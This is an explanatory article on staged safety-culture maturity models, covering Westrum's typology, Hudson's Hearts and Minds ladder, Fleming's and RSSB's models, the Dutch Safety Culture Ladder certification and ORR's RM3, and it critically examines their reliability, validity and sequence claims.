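# Safety culture maturity ladders and staged development models

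## What a staged model of safety culture claims

Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and working habits that shape how an organization deals with danger. A staged model of safety culture sorts organizations into ordered levels, from those that ignore or conceal danger at the bottom to those that build safety into all their work at the top. Designers of these models usually also claim that an organization can climb one level at a time. In *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications from January 2000 to January 2017 that built or applied such a model, and found the models most often in healthcare, oil and gas, and construction. Safety researchers disagree about how much a grade on one of these ladders means, partly because it can mean several things at once.

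### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded in April 1986. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, trace it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's account of the disaster, which attributed it to a breakdown in safety culture. Official inquiries into two British disasters soon adopted the term. The inquiry into the fire at King's Cross underground station reported in 1988, and the inquiry into the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea reported in 1990. The idea is somewhat older than the term, since Barry Turner had argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that an organization's culture can help cause an accident.

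Definitions of safety culture differ in which organizations they cover. Britain's Health and Safety Commission defined it in 1993 as the product of individual and group values, attitudes, skills and behaviour, which determines how committed an organization is to its safety programme and how well it runs it. In *Safety Culture*, a paper given at a workshop in Siena in December 1999, Patrick Hudson prefers to reserve the term for organizations that have already made some progress, since the others have only "formal and superficial structures". A maturity ladder needs the broader definition, because even a company on the bottom level must have a safety culture, though a bad one.

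Safety climate is what employees say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Safety culture is the deeper assumptions and habits behind those answers. A questionnaire gives only what Glendon and Stanton call "a snapshot of selected aspects" of that culture.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can steer that deeper layer. Glendon and Stanton describe two schools. Functionalists regard culture as something managers can shape to serve the organization's aims. Interpretive researchers think it grows out of interactions among everyone in the organization and belongs to no one group, so a manager who tries to change it quickly will probably fail. Ladders fit the functionalist view, because anyone who sets a target level for a factory assumes that the factory has one culture (or near enough), that some cultures are better than others, and that management can move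 the factory from one to another.

### Levels, descriptors and grids

A maturity model is a set of ordered levels, each with a description, against which someone grades an organization. According to *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (Poeppelbuss, Niehaves and colleagues, 2011), most designers also assume that each level is better than the one before and that an organization that has climbed does not easily slip back. Safety culture models typically have five levels, each with a name and a general summary. They also have several dimensions, which are aspects of the organization, such as incident reporting or training, that assessors can grade separately. A maturity grid lists the levels across the top and the dimensions down the side, and each cell describes what that aspect looks like at that level.

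The staged form came from quality control. Philip Crosby, an American quality consultant, published his Quality Management Maturity Grid in *Quality Is Free* (1979). The grid describes five stages that companies pass through, which he named uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. C2 Wiki's *Quality Management Maturity Grid* lists its six dimensions: management's understanding of quality, the standing of the quality department, how problems are handled, the cost of quality as a percentage of sales, the actions taken to improve, and a summary of the company's overall approach to quality. Intellect's *Why Top Management Is Key to Quality Management*, an article by a software vendor, quotes several of the grid's entries. At the first stage, management has "no comprehension of quality as a management tool" and tends to blame the quality department. At the last stage, the head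 of quality sits on the board. The summary row runs from "We don't know why we have problems with quality" to "We know why we don't have problems with quality."

One of Crosby's rows, cost as a percentage of sales, measures an outcome, so a company that loses a lot of money to defects cannot score well on it, however good its attitudes are. The safety grid that Hudson printed in 1999 has rows for communication, attitudes, the role of the safety department and behaviour, but none for accidents. Whether companies that rate well on that grid also have few accidents therefore has to be tested separately.

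Crosby's grid inspired the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scheme for software developers, as Mark Paulk, who helped write it, said on CMCrossroads' *E-Talk Radio* (2000). Of the 41 safety models in Goncalves Filho and Waterson's review, six took their levels from the software scheme and 28 came from a different source.

### Westrum's three types

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, began in the late 1980s to sort organizations by what they do with information, above all with news that something is wrong. Failures to pass on a warning figure in many major accidents, so this is a reasonable place to look. He distinguished three types, pathological, bureaucratic and generative. Hudson reproduces the scheme, which comes to this:

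| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People hide it | People may ignore it | People go looking for it |
| Those who bring bad news | Managers punish them | Managers tolerate them | Managers train them |
| Responsibility | People shirk it | Each department minds its own | People share it |
| Links between departments | Managers discourage them | Managers allow them, without enthusiasm | Managers reward them |
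| Failure | People cover it up | Those involved get justice and mercy | People ask how it happened |
| New ideas | Managers crush them | They cause problems | People welcome them |

An operator notices a pump seal leaking slowly. In a pathological plant, she learns to keep quiet about it. In a bureaucratic plant, she fills in a form, which goes to the maintenance department and perhaps no further. In a generative plant, somebody thanks her and checks the other pumps of the same make.

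Westrum traced the differences to whether leaders care most about their own power, their department's interests or the job itself, and he thought a change of leader could turn one type into another. His scheme is a typology rather than a ladder, since a new captain might take a ship from the worst type to the best in months, or the reverse. Hudson credits Westrum with having laid out a "natural and evolutionary progression", but the three types alone do not form one. Hudson's group at Leiden University, working with oil and gas companies and with Westrum's cooperation, renamed the middle type calculative and added a reactive level below it and a proactive level above it. This produced the five-level ladder that most later designers copied.

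### Five claims in one ladder

Someone who grades a company on a ladder may be committed to as many as five claims:

1. Distinctness: the levels are separate conditions, and most organizations fit one of them better than its neighbours.
2. Order: the levels run in a single line from worse to better.
3. Sequence: organizations pass through the levels in that order and do not skip any on the way up.
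4. Reliability: independent assessors, or the same assessor on another day, give an organization the same level.
5. Validity: organizations on higher levels have fewer accidents.

Hudson's 1999 paper is a convenient place to examine these claims, because he holds some version of all five and is fairly open about where he is guessing.

He is less firm about the levels being distinct than a reader of his grid might expect. He places cultures "along a line" and remarks that calculative organizations all look much alike, while each generative one is a little different because its people have organized it around their particular tasks. This makes the top level hard to recognize in advance. A site can also score high on one dimension of a grid and low on another, for example if it has spotless housekeeping but hardly any incident reports. Its overall level then depends on the rule the assessor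 uses to combine the scores, and if the scores vary widely, that single level may not describe the site in any meaningful way.

The levels in a staged model can be ordered in a weak sense, where a higher level is preferable, or in a strong sense, where each level builds on what people put in place at the level below, as algebra builds on arithmetic. Hudson means the strong sense. He argues that a proactive company still runs the systems it set up when it was calculative.

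His argument that companies move through the levels in order is an inference from how he defines those levels. He writes that it "appears logical, at least" that no company can go from reactive to proactive without a calculative period, and that it is "probably impossible" to jump from pathological to calculative. He says that his group had been studying oil and gas companies, but he does not follow any one company from level to level. He also thinks companies can revert, contrary to the usual assumption that maturity lasts. In his account, this happens when the manager who championed the change leaves, or when things go well and management decides that the problem is solved.

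His only support for the grid's reliability is a remark in a caption that it "has served as a reliable discrimination test". He gives no figures for how often assessors agreed. If two assessors cannot agree on a company's level this year, nobody can tell whether it has moved since last year, or whether companies on high levels have fewer accidents than companies on low ones. Sequence and validity therefore cannot be tested until someone has shown reliability. But reliability alone does not establish either, because two assessors who trained with the same consultant may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

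Of the five claims, validity needs the most explanation. Hudson asserts that safety performance improves as the culture matures, but gives no company's accident record in support. He also concedes that a calculative company can build up "an impressive safety record", which weakens the link somewhat. The link may also depend on the type of accident. Personal safety is the prevention of individual injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, while process safety is the prevention of explosions, releases and other major accidents, and a company can be good at one and poor at the other. Even where high levels and few accidents go together, the reason may be that rich, well-run companies have both, in which case climbing the ladder would not by itself prevent accidents.

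### An invented factory

Suppose two assessors separately visit a factory that makes paint solvents and rate it on a five-level ladder. At level 1, managers hide danger; at level 2, they act only after an accident; at level 3, they run safety by rules, audits and statistics; at level 4, staff look for problems before they happen; and at level 5, safety is part of every job. Both assessors choose level 2.

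Then a new manager arrives. She spends her mornings on the shop floor, asks the operators what worries them, and fixes the problems they name. Two years later, staff report forty near misses a month, up from three. Recordable injuries have fallen from twelve a year to six, which lowers the recordable injury rate (injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or about 100 full-time workers for a year) from 4 to 2. The assessors return and, again working separately, both choose level 4.

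The ladder is reliable here, since the assessors agreed both times. Its levels are also in the right order, at least in a weak sense, because hardly anyone would prefer to work in the old factory. But it gets the sequence wrong, because the factory went from level 2 to level 4 without ever having the audits and inspection schedules of level 3.

The claim that companies pass through the levels in order becomes true by definition if its defenders say that level 4 includes everything in level 3. A factory without audits could then never have been on level 4, and the two assessors who agreed that it was must both have been wrong. No company's history could count as evidence against the claim.

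In the third year, a relief valve on a storage tank sticks and the tank ruptures. No operator had mentioned the valve because it had shown no sign of trouble, and nobody was following its inspection schedule. The factory's higher level did go with fewer injuries but gave the owners no information about the tank, so the rating was valid for personal safety but not for process safety. The rating could easily have been unreliable too. If one of the assessors had spoken only to the night shift, whom the manager never meets, he might well have chosen level 2 again, and it would then be doubtful whether the factory had a single level.

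### How much each use needs

Poeppelbuss and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a maturity model: to describe where an organization stands, to compare it with others, and to prescribe what it should do next. The three purposes depend on the five claims to very different degrees.

The least demanding use of a staged model is to start a discussion. A supervisor and six fitters read along one row of a grid, and each picks the cell that sounds like their site. For this, the descriptions have to be recognizable, and people have to agree roughly which end of the row is better. The ratings need little reliability, because the purpose is to discuss the gap between the supervisor's choice and the fitters'. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suspect that most safety culture ladders work this way. Few of the publications in their review tested reliability or validity, so they interpret the models as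 tools for developing an organization, where the process may matter more than the resulting grade. Crosby wanted slightly more from his grid. He recommended it for comparing a company with its own past and ambitions, and as a compass, which requires ordered stages and grading that is consistent enough from year to year.

The claim that organizations must climb the levels in order affects spending once managers use the ladder as a plan. A company on level 2 that believes it must pass through level 3 will spend several years on audits and paperwork before it tries anything else, and some of that work is unnecessary if the claim is false. Designers do not always state such beliefs. *Assessing organizational capabilities*, a review by Maier, Moultrie and Clarkson of 24 maturity grids from many fields, focuses particularly on the assumptions about organizational change implicit in the wording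 of the ratings.

Certification and comparison between companies require the most evidence. If a client prefers a bidder on level 4 to one on level 3, different assessors at different sites need to mean the same thing by those numbers. If the client's reason is safety, the levels must also be valid for the kind of accident the client has reason to fear. Grades are harder to trust when they help win contracts, because managers then have a motive to mislead the assessor. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn of manipulation and gaming where companies use the results for benchmarking. The client doesn't need evidence that companies move through the levels in order, because it doesn't matter how the bidder reached level 4 as long as it is there.

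## Shell's Hearts and Minds programme and the five-level ladder

The five-level ladder grew out of Tripod, a research programme on accident causation funded by the oil company Shell. In *The Human Factor*, Hudson (2014) dates its start to the beginning of 1987. James Reason, a British psychologist, had proposed the idea of pathogens, weaknesses that lie hidden in an organization until something sets them off. Willem-Albert Wagenaar, a Dutch psychologist, had written about the "impossible accident", one that the people involved could not imagine beforehand. The researchers focused mainly on major accidents and treated personal safety as secondary. A year and a half into their work, the Piper Alpha platform exploded.

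### Piper Alpha and the safety management system

The Piper Alpha fire killed 167 men in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought it most likely that gas condensate escaped when the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve. Australia's civil aviation regulator quotes his criticism of Occidental, the platform's operator, in a booklet for pilots (CASA, 2021). Cullen did not fault the company's safety policy or organization, but he said that what "existed or took place on Piper" put the quality of its management of safety in question.

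According to Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, regulators before Cullen's proposals mostly told companies which equipment and procedures to have. An auditor might count the fire extinguishers to check that there were as many as the law required. Cullen proposed that society should set the goals and let each company decide how to meet them. In return, a company had to run a safety management system, with plans, checks and corrections, and write a safety case, a document giving evidence that the system controls the hazards.

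Shell had already adopted eleven safety principles in the 1980s, drawing on the experience of the chemical company DuPont. Hudson thinks they were all sensible but none showed anyone how to act. Under the new system, staff first listed the hazards in a register, which ranged from gas releases to hippopotamus attacks. They then judged how likely and how serious each hazard was, decided how to control the important ones, and planned what to do if a control failed. Some people argued at the time that a well-managed site did not need the last step. Hudson told them this view was dangerous, and he later came to see it as a sign that a company was calculative at best.

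Hudson (2007) reports in *Implementing a safety culture in a major multi-national* that the idea of going beyond management systems came from Shell itself. The systems had worked well enough to raise expectations, and the company now wanted an intrinsically motivated workforce, whose members would work safely because they wanted to and not because someone was checking. Hudson's group read the research on motivation and turned this wish into a plan to develop an advanced safety culture.

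This history explains the ladder's shape fairly well. A company that has done only what Cullen asked for is on level 3 of 5. Hudson says the model was intended to show how much room for improvement remained after the management systems were in place, and he did not want Shell's managers to think they had finished at level 3. Shell therefore had two further levels to aim at before anyone had shown that companies on them had fewer accidents.

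### From "bureaucratic" to "calculative"

Hudson's group kept Westrum's pathological and generative types as the two ends of the ladder. According to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, the group went from three levels to five to allow a finer classification, and chose terms that oil workers already knew to make the scheme easier for them to use.

Hudson uses the word "calculative" to stress that managers at this level calculate safety. They rely on quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and they justify a safety measure by comparing its cost with the losses it should prevent. A simple calculation is often enough to persuade them, because accidents turn out to be expensive.

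The new name also changed the idea somewhat. In Westrum's bureaucratic organization, bad news gets stuck between departments. In a calculative one, people may report and graph the news without anyone acting on it. Hudson's favourite example is the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. In Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, he says that the 110 staff on board were submitting over 100 safety cards a day on average, "not that it helped". However, Hudson does not always separate the two ideas, and still writes of "Calculative/Bureaucratic" organizations when he explains why large companies are hard to change.

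The two levels his group added, reactive and proactive, are defined by what prompts work on safety. At the reactive level, an accident prompts it. Flight Safety Australia adds that this can be a passing phase for an otherwise pathological company, so a surveyor may see a reactive company a month after an explosion but not a year later. At the proactive level, senior managers prompt the work by looking for trouble in advance. They still drive safety from the top, whereas in a generative company the people who know the job best have taken over most of that role.

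### The interviews and the level descriptions

Parker, Lawrie and Hudson held 26 semi-structured interviews with experienced oil and gas executives to describe the five levels in terms that people in the industry would recognize. *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture* (2006) presents the resulting short descriptions of how various aspects of an organization look at each level. Some aspects are concrete enough for a visitor to check, and others are abstract.

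The table below summarises Hudson's entries for communication and for health, safety and environment (HSE) work, two of the five aspects in his 1999 grid. It also gives the slogan he later attached to each level.

| Level | Slogan | Communication | HSE work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | "who cares as long as we're not caught" | Nobody gets information or feedback. The company collects only the data that the law requires. | Safety has no status, and good performance earns no reward. People rely on experience. |
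| Reactive | "we do a lot every time we have an accident" | Managers demand data on failures, but deny problems until they have to admit them. Safety is a hot topic after an accident. | The department meets legal requirements. Staff rewrite procedures to prevent the previous accident. |
| Calculative | "we have systems in place to manage all hazards" | Managers produce many graphs and rarely follow them up. Workers report failures and hear little back. | Advisers keep their own statistics. There are a great many procedures, often off the shelf, and few checks that anyone knows them. |
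| Proactive | "we work on the problems that we still find" | Managers go out and ask. Feedback starts to reach the workers through supervisors, and workers want to know why accidents happen. | Advisers promote improvements and try to limit the inconvenience to others. Workers rewrite the procedures. |
| Generative | "safety is how we do business round here" | Managers and workers talk without barriers. Safety is part of ordinary meetings, so there are no special ones. | A small department advises managers on strategy. Workers write a small number of procedures, which they learn in training. |

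The number of procedures and the apparatus around them peak at the calculative level and then fall. A small safety department, few written procedures and considerable freedom for workers can therefore appear at either end of the ladder. In the pathological entry for organizational behaviour, another of the five aspects, the workforce has lots of freedom because managers do not care what it does. To tell the two ends apart, an assessor has to find out why there are so few procedures, which takes longer than counting them.

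Regulators face the same difficulty. Hudson thinks they help companies climb as far as the calculative level and then get in the way, because the law requires the specialized staff and extensive systems that more advanced companies want to drop. He would like regulators to judge companies by what they aspire to. But a pathological company would also want fewer inspections, so it would have good reason to describe itself in generative terms.

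Relying on executives also limits what the framework can show. They described what they had seen using levels taken from Westrum's typology and the additions to it, so their answers could illustrate the levels but could hardly show that there are five. Much of the difference between the upper and lower levels is how far workers trust managers, and an operator or a contractor's welder might have described that trust differently.

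### The tools

Shell and the researchers turned the framework into a set of booklets under the brand name Hearts and Minds. The Energy Institute, a professional body based in London, now publishes them. The Energy Institute's *How to improve safety culture* lists nine key tools. One contains the ladder and is for self-assessment, and others cover problems such as rule-breaking, supervision and driving. Shell wrote the booklets in simple language so that a site could run the workshops without hiring consultants.

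Energy Institute's *Understanding your HSE culture* describes the self-assessment tool and the materials for it. They include presentations for the facilitator, a score sheet, a score calculator and a 90-day plan. A group using them goes through roughly these steps:

1. A facilitator brings together people from one site or department and explains the five levels.
2. The participants read the descriptions for each aspect and mark on the score sheet the level that sounds most like their own workplace.
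3. They total the marks with the calculator and discuss the result, including where they disagree.
4. They turn to their own behaviour, for which there is a separate presentation, and decide what they want to improve.
5. They write down what they will do in the next 90 days.

A group uses its score to choose its next step. If it places itself at calculative on communication, it would read the proactive entry for something it could start doing, such as having supervisors report back on every failure that workers raise. HPOG, which publishes human factors guidance for the oil and gas industry, likewise advises companies to find their level and aim for the next one up. A group that decides its problem is, say, rule-breaking can go on to the booklet on that subject.

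The participants think up the solutions themselves, because Shell reasoned that people would more readily accept actions that came from their own workplace and country. This is a sensible way to run a meeting, but it has an obvious weakness as a measurement because the participants rate themselves. A group with a domineering manager in the room may well choose a higher level than the same group would without him.

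### The theory of change behind the tools

Hudson took the theory from work on addiction by the American psychologists James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente, who had described how people give up smoking, alcohol or overeating in five stages. In precontemplation, a smoker sees no need to change. In contemplation, he accepts that he could stop but does nothing. In preparation, he takes small steps, such as not keeping cigarettes in the house, and often slips back. In the action stage he stops, and in maintenance he has to avoid starting again. He may fall back to an earlier stage at any point, but Hudson says he cannot return to precontemplation because he now knows about the problem.

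For organizations, Hudson expanded the five stages into 14 steps under four headings. A drilling crew that never reports near misses could go through them as follows. Under *awareness*, which has six steps, the crew learns that other rigs report near misses, comes to want the same, and becomes convinced that reporting makes sense and that it can manage it. It also hears about crews that have succeeded and forms its own picture of how the rig would work with reporting in place. Under *planning*, the crew draws up its own plan and decides how to measure progress, and every member commits to the plan. Under *action*, it starts reporting, reviews progress with the emphasis on what went well, and corrects the plan. Under *maintenance*, managers review the change on dates set in advance and check whether people now believe in reporting or merely do it.

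Hudson complains that ordinary company programmes skip most of the first two headings. Head office or a consultant writes the plan, and the crew first sees it at the action stage. He thinks people have to feel a personal need to change, believe that they can, and have control over how they do it.

The tools therefore had to spread by what Hudson calls "pull". Shell usually pushed new initiatives through with an order from the top and a compliance deadline. For Hearts and Minds, the company tried to make sites want the tools and left room for local variation. The strategy ended up combining top-down and bottom-up approaches. Hudson concludes, among other lessons, that large organizations find it hard to move away from command and control, and that managers have to learn to share control.

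A company goes through the whole cycle of change once for each transition on the ladder, so a climb from pathological to generative takes four rounds. Backsliding is a normal part of the cycle, which makes this model more forgiving than the ladder alone. Hudson writes that the move from proactive to generative involves concepts and beliefs that are "incomprehensible to those at lower stages", and that reactive organizations suspect anyone who claims better performance of lying. This is a problem for the self-assessment, in which people at those lower levels read descriptions of the upper ones and say how far away they are. Hudson later says that people found the more advanced cultures desirable and achievable. If they did, either the upper levels are not that incomprehensible, or people were picturing something more ordinary when they read about them.

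The analogy with smoking is also loose. A smoker knows whether he smoked today and can decide to quit, but a company has thousands of people at different stages of wanting to change, and no one person can make that decision for all of them. In the 1999 paper, Hudson supports his 14 steps with research on individual motivation and a colleague's comparison with learning a new golf swing, but he does not compare sites that followed the steps with sites that did not.

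### The first statistical test

If the five levels are distinct conditions, people who work in the industry should see the statements that describe one level as belonging together. Hudson, Parker and Lawrie (2006) tested this in *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity*. They split the level descriptions from the interview study into single statements and turned these into a questionnaire. They then analysed the answers with principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the theory is right, someone who agrees that managers produce graphs without following them up should also tend to agree with other calculative statements, and less so with reactive or proactive ones.

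The results partly supported the framework. The scales built from the statements for each level were generally internally consistent, but there was only partial evidence that the five levels were distinct from one another. Responses did split clearly by desirability. Employees who saw one good feature in their company tended to see the others, and the same was true of bad features. Hudson and colleagues concluded that the framework needed further research to secure its theoretical basis.

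A scale from bad to good would produce this pattern without needing five levels. So would a halo effect, in which workers who like their employer tick the favourable statements and those who have just argued with a supervisor tick the rest. The calculative level is probably the hardest to identify because its description mixes praise and criticism. Under working behaviour, the site is clean and tidy and management cares, but under attitudes, workers regard management as obsessed with safety but not sincere about it. If people sort statements by whether they would like to work in such a place, they will rate some calculative statements as good and others as bad.

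The test gives some support to the weak ordering of the levels, in which a higher level is preferable, but it could not have supported much more. Internal consistency shows that one person's answers fit together, not that two assessors would give the same company the same grade. A questionnaire on how employees see their company cannot show whether the company was on a lower level five years earlier. Nobody in this study compared the answers with accident records.

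### What the programme achieved

The Energy Institute describes its self-assessment tool as one of the most widely used in the world for measuring HSE culture. Hudson calls the ladder an industry standard accepted by the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (OGP). OGP later published *A guide to selecting appropriate tools to improve HSE culture* (2010), to which Hudson contributed. This is good evidence that companies found the ladder useful, or at least attractive, but little evidence about its effect on safety. The endorsements are also less independent of the ladder's designer than they may appear.

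Hudson's accident figures are lost-time injury rates for Shell and for the industry from 1985 to 1999. These rates are the number of injuries that keep a worker off the job per million hours worked. Before 1985, Shell's rate was no better than average. It improved in 1986, which Hudson links to the eleven principles. The industry as a whole improved after 1989, when, he says, management systems began to take effect. He also says that one can infer the effect of management systems from such a chart but not prove it.

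His caution is justified for other reasons too. An analysis of one company found that a considerable part of its fall in lost-time injuries came from moving injured people to restricted work. If a mechanic breaks a finger and spends the next week working at a desk, for example, the injury is not counted as a lost-time injury. Shell also contributes about 30 per cent of the industry average, so part of the industry's improvement is Shell's own. Cullen reported only in 1990, so his requirements cannot explain the start of a fall that began after 1989, though the shock of the disaster might.

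More importantly for the ladder, these figures end in 1999, and Hudson's group presented the Hearts and Minds project at a conference in 2000. The chart therefore covers the years when Shell was building the systems that define the calculative level, so at most it shows that level 3 worked. Hudson says the two levels above it bring further benefits, including less paperwork and fewer audits, because managers who trust their workers do not need to check on them as often. The injury figures are not evidence for or against this claim. They also concern personal safety, whereas the research that led to the ladder was mainly about explosions and other major accidents.

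Hudson discusses how difficult it is to evaluate such a programme in a worldwide company whose circumstances keep changing. Shell was buying, selling and reorganizing businesses throughout, and the sites that asked for the tools were presumably the keener ones. A company that relies on sites to ask for the tools cannot easily keep a comparison group, because the sites without them are those that did not want them.

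### Fleming's model for the British offshore industry

At about the same time, Mark Fleming, a psychologist at the Edinburgh consultancy the Keil Centre, built a five-level model for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and offshore safety. HSE issued it as an offshore technology report dated 2000, but the literature usually cites it as Fleming (2001). HSE's *Why is organisational culture important?* lists this model and the Hearts and Minds toolkit among its resources.

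Flight Safety Australia summarizes Fleming's levels. At the *emerging* level, people treat safety as a technical and procedural matter and regard incidents as part of the job. At the *managing* level, they expect rules to solve safety problems and measure safety by lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong. At the *involving* level, managers realize they need the operators and sometimes cause accidents themselves. At the *cooperating* level, people generally accept that safety matters for ethical and economic reasons, and the company uses leading indicators, which are signs of trouble before an accident, such as overdue maintenance. At the *continually improving* level, everyone expects another accident and works to prevent it.

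Fleming's level names are politer than Hudson's, which may make it easier for a consultant to tell a client its result. The levels also differ in substance. Fleming's lowest level doesn't include concealment, so a company that hides accidents has no natural place on his scale. A company that relies on rules and after-the-fact statistics is at or near level 2 on Fleming's scale, but its closest match on Hudson's is calculative, which is level 3. A manager therefore can't compare a contractor rated "a three" with one rated "a two" unless both used the same ladder.

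The Keil Centre also runs its assessment differently, through two-hour workshops in which staff from a site's main work groups sort cards and discuss ten elements, including visible management commitment, production versus safety, supervision, and contractor management. An outside consultant takes part, whereas a Hearts and Minds group can work without one. BP was an early user, at its Dalmeny and Hound Point site near Edinburgh.

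RSSB, the body that develops safety standards for Britain's railways, uses Fleming's level names in its own model with eleven components. According to RSSB's *5 levels of safety culture*, a company at the top level has gone for years without a recordable accident or a high-potential incident, meaning one that could easily have been serious, and has not grown complacent about it. Hudson's grid doesn't include a company's accident record. Because RSSB's top level does, companies there have few accidents partly by definition, so finding that they do would not be evidence that their culture was responsible.

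The criterion also favours small companies over equally safe large ones. Suppose a firm of 20 people and a firm of 1,000 both have a recordable injury rate of 2 per 200,000 hours. The small firm works about 40,000 hours a year and can expect 0.4 injuries, or 1.2 in three years. If injuries happen independently, its chance of three years without any is e^−1.2, or about 30 per cent. The large firm can expect 60 injuries in the same period and has practically no chance of meeting the criterion.

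All these designers want companies to take the levels in order, but their claims differ. RSSB's *Safety Culture ToolKit* advises against skipping a level, because managers need to develop their own commitment and see why they should involve frontline staff before they try to do so. HPOG says that skipping is "difficult or impossible". A company that skipped a level and did well would be an exception to RSSB's advice and would count strongly against HPOG's claim. It would not count against Hudson's, because his definition of the proactive level already rules out skipping.

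## Dutch and British schemes that grade companies by level

Dutch clients demand a building contractor's grade in tenders, as a certificate or similar proof, and a contractor with too low a grade can lose its contract. By contrast, a crew that rates itself too kindly in a Hearts and Minds workshop mainly misses a useful discussion. Inspectors from Britain's rail safety regulator also grade companies, but they use the levels to guide their own work and do not issue certificates.

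### How auditors award a level on the Dutch ladder

ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, started the Safety Culture Ladder (*Veiligheidsladder*) on 1 July 2012 with its recognised contractors. It handed the ladder over to NEN, the Dutch standards body, in 2016, according to NEN's *Handboek Safety Culture Ladder* (2023). The five levels are Hudson and Parker's, except that NEN calls level 3 "calculating" and level 5 "progressive".

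Under NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder certification scheme* (2023), NEN licenses certification bodies, which send two auditors to each company. Auditors may not audit a company if they worked for it or advised it on its management system in the previous two years. New auditors may grade only up to level 3. NEN also appoints observers who sit in on audits to check whether auditors from different certification bodies judge consistently. These precautions should make grading more reliable, though they do not measure how reliable it is.

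The company first assesses itself. The auditors then analyse that assessment, interview people and visit work sites. In a company with M workers, they must interview at least 0.6√M directors, managers and advisers and 1.2√M operational employees, which is 6 and 12 people respectively in a company of 100. The auditors choose the interviewees and decide whether a supervisor may be present. From level 4 upwards, they also make an unannounced visit, while at level 3 the company decides whether to have one. The company knows that the visit is in the audit plan, but learns only on the day which project the auditors have picked.

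Auditors grade five themes: policy and leadership, knowledge and skills, primary and secondary processes, cooperation with external parties, and learning and improving. Each theme gets one rating for preconditions, such as clear responsibilities and available resources, and another for behaviour. Green means satisfactory, orange means the company partly meets the description and is working on the rest, and red means insufficient. To get a level, a company needs green for behaviour on all five themes and green for preconditions on at least four, with the fifth no worse than orange.

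Under this rule, a company's overall level cannot be higher than its behaviour level on its weakest theme. A company that behaves like level 4 on four themes and like level 3 on the fifth gets level 3. The audit report describes these differences, but it is confidential, so a client normally sees only the overall level.

NEN does not assume that companies move up the levels in order. Auditors compare a company with the descriptions of the level it has applied for, without first checking the levels below, so a company could get level 4 at its first audit. NEN offers no audit at level 1, and awards that level to companies that tried for a higher one, missed it and want to progress. A company that did not care about safety would be unlikely to apply, so level 1 certificates probably go to companies that are better than the level 1 description.

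NEN sells assessments that have similar names but differ in how closely they examine a company. The table shows what NEN's rules imply for a company of 100 workers seeking level 3. An auditor day is one auditor working for one day.

| Product | Highest level available | Auditor days over three years | Interviews in year 1 | What the firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL Original | 5 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 18 | Certificate |
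| SCL | 4 | 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 | 18 | Certificate |
| SCL Light | 3 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 8 | Statement with an indicative level |
| Approved Self Assessment | None | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | No fixed number | Confirmation that it followed the procedure |

### Level 3 as a condition of contract

The Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw is a safety agreement between Dutch construction clients and contractors. Since 1 January 2022, its signatories have required a minimum level from the companies they hire, at first level 2. For some work, they accepted an Approved Self Assessment as equivalent to an indication of level 2. The code's *Handreiking Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen* (2022) explains that they did so because the company was showing that it took the right kind of action. But NEN stresses that the auditor does not check the level in an Approved Self Assessment, so some contractors could count as level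 2 without anyone having graded them.

Since 1 July 2026, the minimum has been level 3. Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw's *Handreiking Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen 2026* (2026) applies this requirement to contracts worth €100,000 or more and exempts firms with fewer than five workers. An SCL Light statement counts as proof, but the self-assessment no longer does. *Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen* (Snoeijer and Velsink, 2026) describes a newer alternative for firms with fewer than 250 workers, VCA-MAX, which adds a behavioural module to an existing contractor safety certificate. ProRail does not accept it for its own work. Normec, a certification company, reported that the University of Antwerp and the research institute TNO were studying whether VCA-MAX is equivalent to the other proofs.

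A contractor without proof can still win the work if it has already booked an audit, and it then has 90 days to produce the proof. If it misses the deadline, the client may declare it in default and stop the work, or end the contract if there is no prospect of quick improvement. The contractor must also check that its subcontractors and most suppliers on site have proof of level 3. A consortium is assigned the level of its lowest-rated member. The signatories prefer to make the level a contract condition because procurement law requires demands to be proportionate, and excluding bidders at the outset could discriminate against a foreign firm unfamiliar with the ladder.

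Most signatories have agreed not to favour bidders on higher levels when choosing a winner. ProRail is the exception, and it required at least level 4 from companies that protect track workers or supply staff for such work (ProRail, 2021). The grid operators TenneT and Gasunie have also adopted the ladder for their contractors, and companies now use it in Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, according to *Safety Culture Ladder*, a page by the certification company TÜV NORD.

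Much depends on level 3, but descriptions of it conflict. Snoeijer and Velsink tell contractors that level 3 means shared responsibility, with everyone reporting incidents and deviations. NEN says that at level 3 attention to safety comes mainly from management, and operators "still feel limited responsibility" for it. NEN places responsibility shared by everyone at level 4. A contractor could therefore pass the audit and still fall short of what its client expects.

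### RM3, a ladder without a certificate

Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR) published its maturity ladder, the Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3), in 2011. ORR explained in *Monitoring and review lifting the quality of risk control* (2018) that it built the model because its inspectors could easily find a depot that broke its company's own rules, but had more difficulty showing that the whole management system behind the depot was failing.

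RM3 has five levels, adapted from the software industry's Capability Maturity Model: ad hoc, managed, standardised, predictable and excellence. *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (ORR, 2019) applies them to 26 criteria, from leadership to incident investigation and corrective action. On leadership, for example, an ad hoc company shows no sign of positive safety leadership. At the managed level, some managers lead well but the company does nothing to develop the skill. A standardised company relies on command and the rule book, and at the excellence level leaders exercise power jointly with employees instead of controlling them. Assessors have no separate test for organizational culture and judge it from the signs they noticed under the other 25 criteria.

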